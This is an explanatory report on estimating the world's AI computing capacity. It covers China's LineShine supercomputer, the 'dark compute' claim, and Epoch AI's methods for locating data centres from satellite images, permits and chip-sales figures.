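| LineShine | Yes | 2.74 | 10.9 | about 11,000 |

All three together have less 16-bit speed than 40,000 H100s, and xAI's Colossus had 100,000 in 2024.

LineShine also needs special software. When Zhou and colleagues first ran their largest model on an eighth of the machine, each training step took 40.7 seconds. PyTorch, the standard software for training AI, made poor use of the LX2's fast memory and couldn't overlap calculation with communication as it does on GPUs. After the team rewrote parts of the software, a step took 8.1 seconds. On the full machine they reached 1.2 exaflops at 32 bits, or 24% of the theoretical peak, compared with 36% on CNIS. They fully trained only their smallest model, which has about a billion parameters, and used the larger ones to test speed.

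At 24% utilisation and 16-bit precision, LineShine would need about six years to do as much computation as went into Grok 4. It is much better suited to scientific models like Zhou's, which need higher precision than chatbots, and to simulations that use AI for some of their steps. Xinhua also lists large-model inference among LineShine's uses.

### The "dark compute" claim

In April 2026 the South China Morning Post reported that China might have a "dark pool" of computing power thousands of times larger than its public reports suggested. The Star reprinted the report as *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026). The 6,000 figure is an official total for the whole country divided by the combined score of China's machines on the TOP500.

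At a press conference on 21 April, Zhang Yunming, a vice-minister of industry and information technology, put China's official total of "intelligent computing power" at 1,882 exaflops at the end of March, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). The government had therefore publicly announced the supposedly dark computing power. For the ratio to be 6,000, China's machines on the November 2025 list must have totaled about 0.3 exaflops. The fastest of them had less than 0.1 exaflops.

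The official figure of 1,882 exaflops is for 16-bit arithmetic, as the World Internet Conference (2026) specified, whereas the TOP500 uses 64-bit. The South China Morning Post acknowledged this and estimated that the figure would be between 120 and 230 exaflops by the TOP500's standard. On that estimate, the difference in precision inflates the ratio by a factor of 8 to 16, and the corrected ratio is roughly 400 to 700.

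Most of the remaining difference comes from comparing a whole country's data centres with a few old machines. Sugon exhibited what China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) called China's first domestically produced AI cluster with 100,000 accelerator cards. If each card were as fast as one of CNIS's, the cluster would have a 16-bit peak of 47 exaflops, or 2.5% of the official total. A large training run depends on how much capacity is in one place, which a national total doesn't show.

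The ratio also depends heavily on a single entry. LineShine's score raised China's total on the list to about 2.5 exaflops, which cut the ratio from 6,000 to around 750 without any change in the official figure. Xinhua has since reported a new official figure of 2,185 exaflops for the end of June, 177% more than a year earlier, which brings the ratio back up to about 870. By this measure, China's computing power is hardly less visible on the list than the world's as a whole. The world ratio is around 760, if we treat Epoch AI's 15 million H100-equivalents as H100s and divide their 16-bit peak by the combined score of all 500 machines.

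The headline was also wrong to contrast the official total with "current estimates", since a TOP500 score isn't an estimate of national capacity. The June figure has the same 16-bit peak as about 2.2 million H100s. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* instead estimates the computing needed to serve China's AI users and train its models, which comes to a minimum of about 558,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.8 million if the chips are busy only 20% of the time. The official figure falls within that range, but the range is wide and its upper end depends on a guess about idle chips. The ministry's total could still be wrong, and outsiders can't tell from it how many smuggled chips it includes. But there is no sign of a hidden stock thousands of times larger than analysts had thought.

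### The case for and against naming Chinese clusters

A database that named each Chinese cluster and its chips would make such claims easier to check. Epoch AI has one, which began with work by Pilz and colleagues, but the public version omits the names of Chinese systems and rounds their numbers to one significant figure. Epoch AI says this is to protect its public sources and make owners less likely to remove information. It made this choice after reports that China had become less open in response to growing coverage by American think tanks. Trusted researchers may get the full data on request.

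The anonymising removes a lot of detail. Rounding makes a cluster of 14,900 chips appear as 10,000 and one of 15,100 as 20,000, so a published value can be off by a third. These errors partly cancel out in a national total, but they make individual clusters hard to compare. The owner is blank for about 200 of the 482 records, probably in most cases because the system is Chinese, so outsiders can't easily check whether CNIS, for example, appears twice.

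The main argument for anonymising Chinese clusters is that publicity could lead owners to remove the sources. Much of what outsiders know about these clusters comes from pages that a company or local government can delete in minutes, leaving later researchers without them. The TOP500's history gives this worry some support, because Chinese centres once entered their machines willingly and the largest ones disappeared from the list after the sanctions. But the sanctions may have been the reason, rather than publicity alone, and Epoch AI doesn't cite a case in which its own database led an owner to remove anything.

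On the other hand, anonymising hides the data mainly from people who pose little threat to the owners. A foreign intelligence service can read the same public pages and has better sources, while journalists and independent researchers lose the means to catch mistakes. Anonymising also makes comparisons uneven, because the American clusters in the database keep their names and exact numbers. Satellite images can still show a site as large as Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, even if web pages about it are deleted.

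The case for keeping a cluster anonymous is strongest when the only source is an obscure tender or a local government notice. It is weak when the owner advertises the cluster, as Sugon did by showing its 100,000-card machine at a public conference in Shanghai. Epoch AI could name advertised clusters and keep the rest anonymous with little risk to its sources.

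## How much can outsiders find from announcements, permits and satellite images?

Outsiders can find many of the world's largest AI data centres and usually estimate their IT power to within a factor of 1.4. Epoch AI's public database, which relies heavily on satellite images and permits, covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026. An older database built mainly from announcements covered only 10–20%. Power is easier to estimate than computing capacity because satellite images usually show a building's cooling equipment but never the chips inside.

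### Collecting announcements

Pilz and colleagues built the older database by searching for what owners and journalists had published. They ran automated Google searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster" in 12-day windows from January 2019 to March 2025, with extra searches for each country and year. They then used the language model GPT-4o to extract the names and chip counts of machines from more than 20,000 web pages. This gave about 2,500 candidates, which the team checked by hand. They also drew on the TOP500, MLPerf results and Epoch AI's list of notable AI models, and two Chinese-language analysts searched for systems in China and Hong Kong.

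They ended up with 501 systems from 2019 to early 2025, each with at least 1% of the speed of the leading machine of its day. To find out how much they had missed, they compared their totals with public estimates of how many chips the manufacturers had made and how many the largest companies owned:

| Chips or owner | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 20–37% |
| AMD MI300 | 18% |
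| Nvidia A100 | 8–16% |
| Google TPUs | under 4% |
| Nvidia H20, made for the Chinese market | 0% |
| Meta | 43% |
| Microsoft | 14–25% |
| Google, H100s only | 5% |
| ByteDance | 3% |
| Apple | 0% |

Nvidia and AMD sell to many companies that advertise their clusters to attract customers. Google kept its TPUs in its own data centres and had little reason to describe more than a few of them. The search terms also favoured Nvidia because they included three of its chips and no TPU.

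Some of the gaps come from the team's own rules. They knew of 30,000 H20s that probably belonged to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, but left them out because they couldn't tell whether the chips were all in one place. The totals used to measure coverage are also uncertain. Apple's 0% is a share of 180,000 H100s, which the team estimated by multiplying Apple's reported server purchases by eight. The H100 range is slightly too high, since the team lists 830,000 chips out of an estimated 2.5 to 4.5 million, or 18–33%.

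In a check more relevant to frontier training, they took the 25 largest known training runs as of March 2025 and looked for a machine in the database that could have done each one. They found a plausible machine for 12. In three of those cases, they knew of the machine only because the developer had described it when reporting on the model. In the other nine, hardware announcements had led them to it. Coverage varied by developer, with a plausible machine for all three of Meta's models on the list, one of OpenAI's four and none of Anthropic's three.

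Such uneven coverage makes company shares close to meaningless. The database contains 149,000 H100s for Meta and 8,000 for Google, a ratio of almost 19 to 1. The public figures Pilz and colleagues used for comparison are 350,000 and 170,000, or about 2 to 1, and they leave out Google's TPUs. Because of this unevenness, the team didn't analyse shares by company or chip type.

They trusted their country shares more, about 75% of the total for the United States and 15% for China, because coverage seemed similar in both countries. In every year from 2020 to 2024, the database contained 10–20% of China's total 16-bit capacity as estimated by the market-research firm IDC.

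That supports the rough size of the shares, but it doesn't make the trends reliable. Coverage of China doubled from 10% to 20% between 2023 and 2024, so Chinese capacity grew 3.5-fold in the database but only 1.7-fold in IDC's figures. The database also shows China's share rising to about 40% at the start of 2022 and then falling, and Pilz and colleagues say they don't know whether the rise was real. Governments are more open about their machines than companies are, so the companies' share of about 80% is more likely to be too low than too high.

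Epoch AI has since marked this dataset as deprecated and sends users to its database of data centres, which starts from buildings.

### Checking announcements against the ground

Announcements can also be wrong, but satellite images can help check them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares statements by the data-centre company Khazna with images of its 100-megawatt site in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. Khazna announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground. A free satellite image from the day before shows disturbed earth inside a new perimeter, so the announcement was accurate.

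On 21 April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but eighteen days earlier the builders hadn't finished the foundations, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures". It also pushed back its schedule. It had first promised a working data centre by the third quarter of 2025, and in April it gave December 2026 as the date for completing an initial phase. A database using the first date would have counted the site more than a year too early.

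The study's author also worked on Epoch AI's database, so the study is a useful guide to reading images but not an independent test of Epoch AI's results.

### From a satellite image to IT power

Epoch AI usually learns of a site from company announcements, news reports, social media or other databases, according to its *Methodology*. For example, the New York Times reported that Amazon was building in Mississippi. The researchers knew only that some of the sites were in Madison County, so they searched satellite images of the area for freshly cleared land, zoomed in on the buildings there, and recognised the design from an Amazon data centre in Indiana. They sometimes find one site while looking for another, as when they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while searching for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in Ohio.

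From above, a data centre looks much like a warehouse, with a large, pale, flat roof. Unlike a warehouse, it has rows of cooling units with fans, on the roof or beside the walls, and a line of backup generators, which look like long boxes without fans. It also has a substation nearby, where the site takes power from the grid. Loading bays and lorries are signs of a warehouse.

The researchers then use two kinds of satellite images. The European Sentinel-2 satellites photograph the same places often, and their images are free. Each pixel covers about ten metres, which is enough detail to see when builders clear the land and put on a roof. To count fans, they need commercial images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less. A recent commercial image costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

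Permits can contain details that satellite images don't show. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application gives the number of generators and the capacity of each. Operators have often bought enough backup to run the whole site, so the total capacity is a fair guide to the site's peak power. This method is becoming less reliable because the largest AI data centres increasingly have much less than full backup. The applications may also contain blueprints, the owner's name and the number of planned buildings, which an image can't show before construction starts.

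The central step is to count the cooling units. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling a building needs depends on its power. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model that predicts a unit's capacity from the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's floor area. Two formulas turn the result into power:

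**IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

**total facility power = IT power × peak PUE**

The cooling overhead accounts for the additional heat from lights and power supplies. PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of a site's total power to its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other owners unless it has better evidence.

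The cooling model can be checked against a permit document for Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska. One building there has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model's estimate of their combined capacity was 210.5 megawatts. The permit document lists the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By the industry's standard conversion, three gallons a minute remove 4,396 watts of heat, so the permit figure comes to about 212 megawatts, within 1% of the model's estimate.

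This confirms the cooling capacity but not the IT power. A cooling overhead can't be larger than the peak PUE, so the first formula would give at least 175 megawatts of IT power for the building. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists only 79 megawatts per building and doesn't explain the difference. Google may have installed spare towers, or the lower number may be based on other evidence. Even a near-perfect count of the cooling equipment can leave the IT power uncertain by a factor of two.

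### From IT power to chips

If the owner hasn't disclosed its chips, Epoch AI works out the likely type from its estimates of what each company has bought, assuming that chips start work one quarter after they are sold. Two more formulas give the computing capacity:

**number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)**

**H100-equivalents = number of chips × 8-bit FLOP/s per chip ÷ 1.979×10¹⁵**

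The server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking inside an AI server, and the IT overhead covers computing equipment outside those servers. For Nvidia's GB200 racks, the two together raise the power draw to about 1.74 times that of the chips alone.

Epoch AI has six sources for the power of each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, including cooling equipment, chip numbers and company reports. The estimates range from 139 to 190 megawatts of total facility power per building, and Epoch settled on 147. Crusoe, which built the campus, reported 103 megawatts of IT power per building. The ratio of total power to IT power is therefore 1.43, close to the default of 1.4.

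The first building has B200 chips, each rated at about 1,200 watts, in GB200 racks. Multiplying by 1.74 gives 2,088 watts per chip, so 103 megawatts would supply about 49,000 chips. Each chip in these racks has an 8-bit peak of about 5×10¹⁵ FLOP/s, 2.5 times an H100's, which gives the building about 125,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists 127,000, based on about 50,000 chips. Either figure is nearly nine times the capacity of Microsoft's Eagle, and the campus has eight such buildings.

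Abilene is an easy case because the companies have disclosed so much. At Omaha, Epoch AI has to infer which generations of TPU Google installed. It gives all five existing and planned buildings the same 79 megawatts of IT power, so its estimates of their computing capacity differ only because of the chips it expects them to contain: 40,000 H100-equivalents for the first, which opened in 2024, 111,000 for the third and about 400,000 for the fifth, due in 2028.

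Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images were of limited use for tracking computing power because they reveal little about the number of chips, their type or their electricity use. The Federation of American Scientists replies that images can still verify construction and give a broad idea of capacity. Epoch AI's results since then support the Federation's more optimistic view on power, but Heim and Pilz are still right about chip type.

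### How large the errors are

Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its IT-power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site listed at 100 megawatts, that range is about 71 to 140 megawatts.

The evidence for this is decent but thin. Epoch AI obtained a true cooling capacity in only two cases, and its model was almost exactly right both times. In other cases, the model's estimates were 77–118% of the figures available for comparison, such as estimates based on the number of chips. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model after seeing some of those figures, and the errors were larger before the adjustment. Testing the model on sites that weren't used to adjust it would provide better evidence. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a cooling unit's real capacity could be between half and twice the prediction, depending on how the operator runs it.

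Misidentifying the type of cooling can cause a much bigger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, and the model estimated that the building used 1.5 gigawatts. They caught the mistake because a building of that size couldn't plausibly use so much power, but a 50% error would have been much harder to notice.

The method also works only when satellite images show the cooling equipment. Amazon's standard building has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. The cooling model doesn't cover these buildings, so Epoch AI relies on other evidence. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips are packed more tightly and give off more heat.

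Substations can help check estimates of a site's power capacity where a utility has published some figures. xAI's Colossus site in Memphis had a small older substation, and the local utility marked a planned 150-megawatt one on a satellite image. A third later appeared that was about the same size as the planned one, which suggested another 150 megawatts and matched the utility's own announcement. Together, the three fit the site's published capacity of 300 megawatts. Epoch AI's cooling-based estimates for Colossus ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, according to the Federation of American Scientists. That range included the true figure but was too wide to distinguish between 130,000 chips and 330,000, if each needed as much power as the 200,000 xAI did have.

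### Telling whether a site is running

A building that looks finished from above may still be empty. In Abilene, the third and fourth buildings looked complete on 24 March 2026, though fewer cars were parked there than at the first two. On 22 April Oracle, which owns the chips, posted that 200 megawatts were operational, enough for only two buildings. Epoch AI therefore estimated a late May start for the third and fourth, two months after they had looked complete.

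Oracle then told investors on 10 September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts in total, an average of 103 megawatts each. The change log in Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* shows that the database didn't include the fifth and sixth buildings until 28 October, so for seven weeks its figure for one of the world's largest AI data centres was a third too low.

Epoch AI assumes that the last two buildings opened on 1 November, because in March the eighth looked about as advanced as the third had looked seven months before it was due to open. Oracle has given no date for them, and the newest detailed image is from July. The two buildings make up a quarter of the roughly one million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI lists for the site.

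Heat is more direct evidence than parked cars, which show only that staff are there. A thermal camera can detect warmth from chillers, substations and the roofs of data halls. Epoch AI uses thermal images and video from drones at some sites to determine when the sites start working and what kind of cooling they use, though it doesn't report how accurate this is. Satellites may soon do the same without a flight nearby. The British company SatVu launched the thermal satellite HotSat-2 on 30 March 2026, with a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. The Federation of American Scientists expects this to be sharp enough to pick out individual buildings and some of their equipment, but has not tried it on data centres.

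The turbines at Colossus show what aerial photographs can reveal and why heat measurements would add useful information. According to the Federation, xAI was allowed 15 temporary gas turbines at the site in 2024. Aerial photographs taken for the Southern Environmental Law Center on 31 March 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and in July it received approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October shows 12.

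These were ordinary photographs, so they showed that xAI had installed the turbines but not how many were burning gas. A thermal image could have shown that. A row of hot turbines would also be good evidence that the data centre was running, since a company has little reason to generate power for idle buildings.

### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is harder to study than Abilene because there are fewer documents. Epoch AI lists regulatory filings among its evidence for Abilene and Omaha but not for Horinger, where it relies on satellite images, the cooling model, company disclosures and what it knows about Huawei's chips.

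Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* reconstructs the campus building by building. Work began on three zones in October 2023, after an official ceremony, but Epoch AI counts only the two that later got enough cooling for AI. It dates the start of the first AI building to June 2025 because an image showed coloured smudges on some cooling fans. Many satellites record red, green and blue light a fraction of a second apart, so a spinning fan shows up in a slightly different position in each colour. In March 2026 an image showed what appeared to be water vapour above the same building's towers, a sign that it was still working. Two more buildings had moving fans by May and August.

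Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Horinger campus had about 170 megawatts of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents in November 2026. To correct both figures for empty racks, it assumes that each building has the same share of occupied racks as the wider Horinger development area, reportedly about 76%. The share at Huawei's campus could easily be different, and photographs of the outside would not show it.

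The correction also seems to explain the capacity of "up to 286 megawatts" given in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026). Epoch AI expects a fourth building to bring the campus to 216 megawatts in late December, and dividing that by 0.76 gives 284.

Cottier and Bye conclude that Horinger has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data centre near Memphis. Horinger has 18% of Colossus 2's IT power, so Huawei's less efficient chips account for much of the gap. The power estimate is based on equipment that anyone with the images can count, but the computing estimate also depends on whether Epoch AI has correctly identified the chips Huawei installed.

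On 6 November 2026 Epoch AI cut its estimate for another Huawei site, in Wuhu, by almost half, from 97,000 H100-equivalents to 53,000, because it changed its assumptions about which chips were there. The IT power figure hardly changed, from 199 megawatts to 197. Epoch AI had previously assumed about 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. The new estimate has only 23,000 of them, alongside other Ascend models and nearly 84,000 Nvidia H20s, which have a much lower peak speed.

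The owner can also be uncertain. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a larger site in the same region, with 123,000 H100-equivalents. It lists the chips as "possibly" belonging to ByteDance. Until late October, the database listed their owner as VNET, a data-centre company.

### How much of the world the database covers

Epoch AI launched its data-centre database in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which held about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that by September 2026 the database covered 86 sites and 44% of capacity. Epoch AI's *Data centers* reports 96 sites in late November, with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of IT power. The estimated share for 3 December was 46%, so ten more sites had added only two percentage points. The world total keeps growing, and new sites tend to be smaller once the largest are included.

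The remaining 54% includes many older clusters that Epoch AI leaves out by choice, because it mostly limits itself to data centres that opened in 2024 or later. It also starts with the largest sites, at least in the United States. It acknowledges that many data centres are below 100 megawatts and could together provide a lot of computing power. These are hard to find from above because a company can put a small one in an existing office or industrial building without the usual rows of cooling units. Some owners may also be hiding sites deliberately, but the coverage figure can't show how many.

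A company with more staff can map far more buildings. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis tracks more than 1,000 data centres in China alone, with over 24 gigawatts of capacity, while published estimates of the country's total differ by a factor of 15. SemiAnalysis's count isn't limited to AI, and the firm sells its data rather than publishing it, so outsiders can't check individual entries as they can with Epoch AI's.

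Epoch AI's database groups buildings into one site if they have a common owner or operator and are less than about 10 kilometres apart, whether or not a network connects them. A site is therefore not always a single cluster, and the database is better at showing how much capacity a company has in one area than how many chips could work on the same training run.

The 90% interval around the 46% runs from 30% to 79%, so the missing share could be about 21% to 70% of the world's capacity. If errors at individual sites are independent, they explain little of this range, because overestimates at some sites offset underestimates at others. With 96 sites and Epoch AI's usual margin of error, the estimate of combined IT power should be right to within about 10%.

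Errors that affect every site don't cancel out. If chips usually take two quarters to go into service instead of one, Epoch AI has credited many buildings with newer and faster chips than they contain. The world total is also uncertain, because Epoch AI gets it by adding up estimated chip sales. Its *AI chip sales* gives 90% intervals for many of those estimates because chip companies don't consistently disclose how many they sell. If actual sales were a third lower than Epoch AI estimates, the same 96 sites would account for 69% of the world's capacity.

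## What can chip sales reveal about computers nobody has announced?

Chip sales suggest that in late 2026 a little over half of the world's AI computing capacity, roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, was at sites missing from Epoch AI's public database. Most of that capacity probably belongs to large, well-known companies. Sales figures show roughly how much capacity exists and who bought it, but not where it is. The margin of error is several times the capacity of the largest known data centre.

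Chip sales can help reveal unannounced computers because a handful of companies design nearly all AI chips. Analysts estimate how many chips these companies have sold, divide them among the buyers, and subtract the capacity that outsiders have already located. The remainder is an estimate of the capacity that outsiders haven't found.

### From revenue to chips

Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter but not how many chips of each model it sells. Epoch AI therefore takes the revenue from computing hardware, splits it among chip models using the company's comments to investors, and divides by an estimated price:

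**chips sold = computing revenue × the model's share of it ÷ average price**

Nvidia's revenue can be used, for example, to estimate how many H20s, a chip made for China, it sold. Its computing revenue was $102.3 billion in the year to January 2025, and H20s accounted for about 13% of that, or $13.3 billion. At an average price of $12,200, that is about 1.1 million chips. Reuters had reported analysts' estimates of about a million. An H20 has only about 15% of an H100's 8-bit speed, so the total is about 160,000 H100-equivalents.

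Price is the least certain part of estimating chip numbers from sales revenue. Epoch AI estimates that the H20 sold for between $10,000 and $15,000 in 2024, which implies anywhere from 890,000 to 1.3 million chips. Nvidia also sells some chips on their own and others inside complete servers, which makes the price per chip harder to determine.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provided a good test of the method when he disclosed the company's total chip sales outside China up to October 2025. He reported 4 million Hopper chips (H100s and H200s) and 6 million of the newer Blackwell chips, but he counted each Blackwell as two because it contains two pieces of silicon, so the comparable number is 3 million. Epoch AI's model had estimated 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. Its Blackwell estimate is 15% too low, but its Hopper estimate is too high, so the errors partly cancel.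 If a Blackwell counts as 2.5 H100s, the model's total is about 7% below Huang's.

### The world total

The world total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published in January 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at around 5 million, roughly a quarter of the world's capacity, which implies a total closer to 20 million at the end of 2025. Shipments in the fourth quarter of 2025 explain most of the difference. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of AI chip shipments, shows the five main designers shipping about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in those three months.

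The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. If sales kept to the 2.5-fold trend, the first three quarters of 2026 added about 22 million H100-equivalents and brought the total to 42 million. Epoch AI's *AI chips* also reports that total capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the roughly 15.5 million H100-equivalents that existed in September 2025 would have grown to about 40 million by September 2026.

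A total of 40 million is an extrapolation, but it should be much closer to the truth than January's figure. Using it lowers the TOP500's estimated share of the world's AI capacity from just under 3% to about 1%.

### Dividing the chips among owners

Nvidia regularly tells investors what share of its data-centre revenue comes from its biggest customers. The share is usually about half, but Nvidia changes which customers it counts. For most of 2025 it gave a figure for large cloud providers, which Epoch AI takes to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. For the quarter ending in January 2026 it gave a figure for hyperscalers, which also include Meta. The percentage barely changed even with Meta included, so the hyperscalers' combined share must have fallen.

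Splitting that half among individual companies takes more guesswork. Epoch AI starts with estimates by Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia, then checks them against each company's capital spending. The analysts had given Meta about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. If that share had stayed at 11% in 2025, Nvidia's chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending. Epoch AI thought this unlikely during an AI building boom, so it raised the share to about 13%. It gives Microsoft 21%, Amazon and Google about 9% each, and Oracle 7–8%.

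Large buyers also pay less per chip, so their share of revenue understates their share of chips. Epoch AI corrects for this with a factor:

**chips per dollar, relative to the average = (1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)**

Here h is the hyperscalers' share of the market and d is their discount. With a share of 50% and a discount of 10%, they get about 6% more chips per dollar than they would at the average price (0.95 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 1.06).

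For some companies, better evidence is available. CoreWeave, the largest of the newer cloud companies that specialise in AI, disclosed that it added 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts of power capacity during 2024, or 1,472 watts per chip. In 2025 it reported its power capacity but not its chip count. Epoch AI used the 2024 ratio for Hopper chips and higher wattages for newer chips to estimate that CoreWeave had about 852,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including chips waiting to be installed. At typical rental prices, the chips in service would have earned $4.9 billion that year, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

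According to Epoch AI, the five hyperscalers held 71% of the world's AI capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies had a little over 5%, not counting smuggled chips, while CoreWeave had about 4% and xAI about 3%. The remaining 17% or so, or 3.4 million H100-equivalents, falls under "Other". Epoch AI's *FAQ* says this category includes smaller cloud companies, projects backed by governments outside the US, businesses that buy their own chips, and scientific laboratories. Tesla, for example, said it had 120,000 H100-equivalents for training in September 2025.

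"Other" is what remains after subtracting every other estimate, so mistakes elsewhere end up in it. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI found in April 2026 that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips. The error had added about a million H100-equivalents, 5% of the world total but a large part of "Other". Epoch AI had published the 71% figure the day before the correction. If that figure relied on the uncorrected total, the hyperscalers' share was nearer 75% and "Other" was about 13%.

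### Subtracting what outsiders have located

If installation takes a quarter, the 40 million H100-equivalents delivered by the end of September are a fair estimate of what was running in early December. Epoch AI estimates that its data-centre database covered 46% of running capacity, which would be 18.4 million H100-equivalents, leaving 21.6 million that it had not located.

The located figure can be roughly checked using power. The five largest sites in the database, led by Colossus 2, have 4.85 million H100-equivalents and 4.4 gigawatts of IT power, or about 1,100 H100-equivalents per megawatt. At that rate, the 15.7 gigawatts that Epoch AI counts across 99 sites would correspond to about 17 million. The true number may be lower because many smaller sites have older or slower chips.

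Subtraction magnifies errors in the larger number. In the table, the world total varies by 25% and the located capacity by 20%, both chosen for illustration:

| Case | World total (millions of H100-equivalents) | Located | Remainder | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 40 | 18.4 | 21.6 | 46% |
| Total 25% lower | 30 | 18.4 | 11.6 | 61% |
| Total 25% higher | 50 | 18.4 | 31.6 | 37% |
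| Located capacity 20% higher | 40 | 22.1 | 17.9 | 55% |
| Located capacity 20% lower | 40 | 14.7 | 25.3 | 37% |
| Lower total, higher located capacity | 30 | 22.1 | 7.9 | 74% |
| Higher total, lower located capacity | 50 | 14.7 | 35.3 | 29% |

A 25% error in the total changes the remainder by 46%. The last two rows give coverage of 74% and 29%, close to the ends of Epoch AI's 90% interval of 30–79%, so errors of about this size would account for the interval. The remainders in those rows differ by more than 27 million H100-equivalents, while Colossus 2, the largest known site by computing capacity, has about 1.5 million. An unannounced cluster the size of Colossus 2 could therefore exist without noticeably changing the result.

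### Why most of the remainder isn't secret

Most of the missing capacity has a known owner. If "Other" still had 17% of the world's capacity in late 2026, it held about 6.8 million H100-equivalents. Even if Epoch AI had located none of those, the other 14.8 million missing H100-equivalents would belong to the hyperscalers, xAI, CoreWeave or Chinese companies. Outsiders know that Google has bought millions of chips, but they don't know which buildings all of them are in.

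Small sites could easily hold the rest. At 1,100 H100-equivalents per megawatt, 21.6 million would fill about 650 data centres of 30 megawatts each. That many ordinary sites is quite plausible, since SemiAnalysis counts over 1,000 data centres of all kinds in China alone.

Some chips that have been sold are still in transit or in storage. Nvidia books a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, and the chips may not reach a data centre for weeks or months. Sales are growing so fast that the latest quarter makes up about a fifth of all the capacity ever sold. Anyone who subtracts located capacity from total sales without allowing for this delay will count millions of chips as missing when they have yet to be installed. The sales total excludes Nvidia's own unsold stock, which was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025.

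Retired chips have a smaller effect. Epoch AI doesn't subtract them from its total, but if sales grow 2.5-fold a year, chips more than three years old make up only about 6% of all capacity sold. Scrapping all of them would reduce the remainder by at most 2 or 3 million.

### Chips that companies make for their own use

Google and Amazon design AI chips mainly for their own data centres, so there is no public price and often no separate revenue figure. Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished chips and orders them from TSMC. Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's statements, then works out a price from the cost of the parts and Broadcom's profit margin:

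**price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)**

A small change in the margin can substantially change the estimated number of chips. Epoch AI used the same formula as a check on Nvidia's B200, which costs about $6,400 to make. The price would be $25,600 at a 75% margin and $32,000 at an 80% margin, so the same revenue would mean a fifth fewer chips at the higher margin.

Epoch AI's 90% interval for Google's TPUs at the end of 2025 ran from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. That 1.4 million gap is larger than all the compute Chinese companies had acquired legally. Epoch AI is least sure of its estimate for Amazon's Trainium chips. It has only one sales disclosure from Amazon, and it uses the large Trainium data centres it has located to set a minimum for the number of chips.

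TPUs are also becoming harder to assign to an owner. Epoch AI used to credit all of them to Google, but Anthropic placed orders worth $21 billion with Broadcom and expected about a gigawatt of TPUs in 2026. That is roughly 600,000 chips, or 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Counting those chips as Google's would overstate Google's share without changing the world total.

Subtracting located capacity from estimated chip sales can reveal capacity that was sold but that nobody has located. It can't reveal chips missing from the sales estimates. Epoch AI's sales data cover only Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon, so they miss the hundreds of thousands of its own MTIA chips that Meta has deployed.

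### Chinese production

Huawei's output is harder to estimate than Nvidia's because Epoch AI has no comparable revenue figures for Huawei's Ascend chips. Epoch AI instead combines outside analysts' estimates and assumes that Huawei sells everything it makes. Voronoi puts Huawei's shipments at 132,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, compared with 2.96 million for Nvidia.

An estimate of chip production based on factory capacity depends on yield, the share of chips on each silicon wafer that work. SMIC makes Ascend chips for Huawei, and even if an analyst knew exactly how many wafers it processed, assuming a yield of 60% rather than 30% would double the estimate.

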